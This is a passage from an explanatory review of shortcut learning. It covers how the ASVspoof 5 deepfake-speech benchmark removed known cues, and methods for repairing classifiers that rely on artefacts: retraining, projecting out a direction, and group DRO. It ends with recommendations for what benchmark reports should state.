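Naming the processing brought no consistent benefit, so Xiao and Dang conclude that processing both classes alike is what removes the shortcut. Some errors remained, so "reduces" would be more accurate. Training also exposed the model to the processing, which could have reduced errors even if there had been no shortcut. Training another version with the processing split unevenly between the classes would help separate these explanations.

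The repair lowered detection EER on clean recordings from 2.61% to 1.84%, but raised it on degraded recordings from 6.20% to 6.62%. The model also became worse at judging whether two fakes came from the same generator, with EER rising from 17.0% to 18.2% on clean pairs and from 30.0% to 33.9% on degraded ones. A generator's usual volume or filtering may be a misleading sign of fakeness but good evidence of which generator made a recording, so removing a shortcut for detection can also remove evidence that helps tell generators apart.

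### How ASVspoof 5 handled known cues

The organisers of ASVspoof 5 tried to remove known cues from the benchmark itself. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark built from audiobooks that volunteers had recorded at home, with about 2,000 speakers, compared with about 100 in earlier editions. The fakes come from 32 attack methods, with eight in the training set, eight in the development set and 16 in the evaluation set. The three sets share no speakers, according to the challenge summary, *ASVspoof 5* (2024).

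Wang and colleagues found five possible shortcuts: peak volume, the length of the silence at the start, its length at the end, total duration and average energy. For example, two of the three attacks they illustrate always scaled the loudest point to exactly 1.0. They processed the development and evaluation recordings, both genuine and fake, as follows:

1. Scale each recording so that its loudest point is 1.0.
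2. Find the silence at each end and cut it at a random point.
3. Choose a random length between 4 and 10 seconds, and keep a continuous piece of that length.

They also removed metadata such as audiobook titles, and compressed genuine and fake evaluation recordings with the same range of methods.

In the second step, the probability of cutting at sample *n* is

Pr(*n*) = exp(−|*x*ₙ|) / Σ exp(−|*x*ᵢ|),

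where *x*ₙ is the height of the sound wave at that sample. This favours quiet points, but only slightly. A point with a height of 0.1 is still 90% as likely as one at zero. The cut therefore removes about half the silence on average. If genuine recordings opened with 0.6 seconds of silence and fakes with 0.2, the averages would fall to about 0.3 and 0.1, and the cue would survive.

The third step probably has more effect, because the source recordings last 10 to 20 seconds and a shorter piece will often begin after the opening silence has ended. After all the processing, the distributions of the five cues were nearly the same for genuine and fake speech. But that comparison pools all the attacks, so it could miss a cue in the output of one of them.

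The processing leaves the pauses between words alone, and an experiment in *ASVspoof 2021* suggests that this was reasonable. Removing those pauses raised one detector's error score from 0.426 to 0.471, while removing the silence at the ends raised it to 0.908, where 1 means that the detector is of no use. But the sound of the silence can still matter in ASVspoof 5. When Staněk and colleagues edited it, one detector accepted nearly every fake.

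Wang and colleagues left the training set unprocessed to encourage methods that avoid shortcuts. According to *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, silence and some measures of energy still separate the classes in that set. A detector can learn these cues in training but gain little from them in the evaluation. It is also tested on shortened recordings that differ from its training data, so a poor score may partly reflect domain shift. Developers can check this by processing the training recordings the same way.

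All eight training attacks generate speech with neural networks, but two other attacks join short pieces of a person's real speech. The two baseline detectors, RawNet2 and AASIST, had EERs of about 79% on one of these two and 60% to 64% on the other. A lack of familiar traces could explain an EER near 50%, but an EER of 79% means that the detectors usually scored the fakes as more genuine than real speech, so they must have responded to something misleading. Another cue left in the training data is one possible cause.

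### Did the ranking of detectors change?

There is little evidence on whether the new design changed how detectors rank. AASIST beat RawNet2 on the ASVspoof 5 evaluation set, with an EER of 29.1% against 36.0%, and had also beaten it on ASVspoof 2019, though in a different study. Error rates are much higher on ASVspoof 5, but the benchmarks differ in their speakers, background noise, compression and attacks as well as in the five cues, and four of the new attacks use a filter tuned to fool AASIST. The increase therefore does not measure the effect of removing the cues.

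The trimming experiments by Müller and colleagues are more informative because they used the same collection throughout. Of the three detectors, the ResNet had the lowest EER on untrimmed recordings and the LSTM the highest, but the order reversed on random slices. With the silence trimmed, all three EERs were within about one percentage point of each other. Removing a cue can change a ranking, though three detectors are too few to show how often this happens.

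Detectors can still achieve low error rates on the processed recordings. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a company's paper about its own detector, reports an EER of 0.14% on ASVspoof 5, compared with 0.38% to 0.79% for four other commercial detectors. The five known cues are unlikely to explain such results, but the detectors may use other cues that nobody has measured.

### Retraining a model to ignore the cue

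Anders and colleagues try to repair models that have already learned a shortcut. To find possible shortcuts, they group the heatmaps for each class, as SpRAy does, and score how clearly the groups separate. They ranked the 1,000 ImageNet classes by these scores, inspected the pictures, and found watermarks on garbage trucks and cartons, grey borders around mountain bikes, and mannequin heads in pictures of stoles, a kind of shawl.

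A high score does not prove a shortcut exists. For swimming trunks, the two most distinct groups contained ordinary pictures of trunks, and the suspicious group, which showed bare torsos, came third. Heatmaps can also highlight cues that a model hardly uses, so the researchers tested the suspected cues by adding them to other pictures.

Their first repair method adds the artefact to pictures of other classes and continues training. They tested it on handwritten digits after colouring 20% of the examples of one digit. The original networks were about 99% accurate on ordinary test digits, but some fell to 10% when every test digit had that colour. After the extra training, the networks did nearly as well on coloured digits as on ordinary ones.

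The results on ImageNet were mixed. The researchers compared each repaired network with one given the same amount of extra training on unedited pictures. When they put a jigsaw pattern on every test picture, the comparison network's accuracy fell sharply, while the repaired network recovered to about 50%. Repair also clearly helped with Chinese characters printed across pictures of cartons, but it made little difference for the garbage truck watermark, which had barely affected either network. None of the repairs visibly reduced accuracy on the original test pictures.

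### Removing a direction from the network

The second method needs no further training of the network. At a chosen layer, a network represents each picture as a list of numbers, *x*. Anders and colleagues train a linear classifier to separate the lists for pictures with the artefact from those without it. This gives a direction *v*, scaled to length 1, which should represent the artefact. They then replace *x* with

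*h*(*x*) = (*I* − *vv*ᵀ)*x* + *vv*ᵀ*z*,

where *I* is the identity matrix and *z* is the average list for pictures without the artefact. The formula resets the part of *x* that lies along *v* to its value in *z* and leaves everything at right angles to *v* unchanged.

For example, suppose the first of two numbers depends only on a watermark and the second only on an animal's shape. Let *x* be (5, 2) and *z* be (0, 2). If *v* is (1, 0), the result is (0, 2), so the watermark's effect disappears and the shape value is unchanged. If *v* is instead estimated as (0.8, 0.6), the result is (1.8, −0.4), so some of the watermark's effect remains and the shape value has changed sign.

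One test used photographs of skin lesions in which colourful plasters appeared only beside harmless moles. A network that treats plasters as a sign of a harmless mole could miss a cancer. Adding *v* to the network's internal numbers at one layer lowered the average probability of the correct diagnosis from 0.97 to 0.30, and the repair restored it to 0.96. This recovery is largely expected, since (*I* − *vv*ᵀ)*v* = 0 means that the repair removes the same direction that the researchers had added. It does not show that *v* represents plasters. The researchers checked this with heatmaps, but pictures of cancers with plasters beside them would be a stronger test.

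Another network classified faces as male or female and used shirt collars as a sign of "male". It was 94.0% accurate. With the repair at a late layer, the changes were:

| Faces | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 8.4% | 0.4% |
| Women | 3.1% | 0.9% |

Overall accuracy fell because there were far more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. If the network had been 94% accurate for both groups, accuracy would have risen by about 0.1 percentage points for men and fallen by about 0.7 for women. This is the opposite of what one would expect from removing a sign of "male". The researchers had estimated *v* from pictures of men only, and in one picture of a woman the method seems to have mistaken long hair for a collar.

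A direction can also combine the artefact with the object. In one group of ImageNet pictures, rounded corners always appeared with the same person wearing the same blue stole. When the researchers removed the direction at a late layer, the heatmaps showed less relevance on the stole and more on the corners.

### Training for the worst-off group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, so a small group has little influence. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

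min over *θ* of max over *g* of (1/*n*_g) Σ ℓ(*θ*; *x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ).

Here *θ* stands for the model's weights, ℓ is the loss on one example, and the sum covers the *n*_g examples in group *g*. For the horse tag, the groups are the four combinations of tag and label. The losses below are invented, and the table assumes that five training photographs without horses carry the tag:

| Group | Photographs | Loss if the model uses the tag | Loss if it ignores the tag |
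|---|---|---|---|
| Horse, tag | 57 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Horse, no tag | 230 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| No horse, tag | 5 | 3.00 | 0.05 |
| No horse, no tag | 4,719 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Average over all photographs | 5,011 | 0.069 | 0.070 |
| Worst group | | 3.00 | 0.40 |

Ordinary training slightly favours the model that uses the tag, while group DRO strongly favours the one that ignores it. Group DRO gives each group a weight and repeatedly increases the weights of groups with high losses.

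The method needs someone to record which training examples have the cue, and it needs examples in every group. If every training fake has a watermark and no genuine recording does, there are no unmarked fakes or marked genuine recordings to learn from. A large network can also memorise a very small group, such as five photographs, without learning to ignore the tag elsewhere. Limiting how closely the network fits its training data can help.

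### When a repair does harm

Anders and colleagues point out that a successful repair should slightly lower accuracy on the original test, because the cue was helping there. But a repair that only damages the model will also lower accuracy. Tests on data where the cue is absent, equally common in every class, or paired with the opposite class can distinguish a successful repair from damage, especially when the results are compared with those of a model that never learned the cue.

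Removing a model's reliance on a suppressor reduces its accuracy even if the edit is perfect. In the example from Haufe and colleagues, a model recovers the label *Y* by adding the nuisance *X₂* to *X₁* = *Y* − *X₂*. If *X₂* is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the model is always right with both inputs, but with *X₁* alone it can be right at most 84% of the time. With a standard deviation of 3, this limit falls to 63%.

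Checking the data first would show that *X₂* is already unrelated to the label and needs no balancing. Adding random amounts to *X₂* during training would also do harm, because it would break the link between *X₁* and *X₂* that the model needs.

### What a benchmark report should state

For each known cue, a benchmark report should state:

- how the cue arose, and whether it may contain legitimate evidence
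- how common it is in each class, separately for the training and test sets and for each source or attack method
- what score a model can achieve from the cue alone
- how a standard model scores with the cue present, removed and moved to the other class, alongside a control model trained without it
- what processing the makers applied, and to which classes and sets.

The published papers on the horse tag don't give its frequency on other photographs or the classifier's AP without it. Wang and colleagues measured how well each of the five cues in ASVspoof 5 separated the classes by itself, which is a good model for other benchmarks. The measurement would be more useful if it were repeated for each attack after processing.

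Benchmark makers should also keep the unprocessed files and, where possible, share them. Other researchers could then check whether the processing removed legitimate evidence or introduced a new cue.
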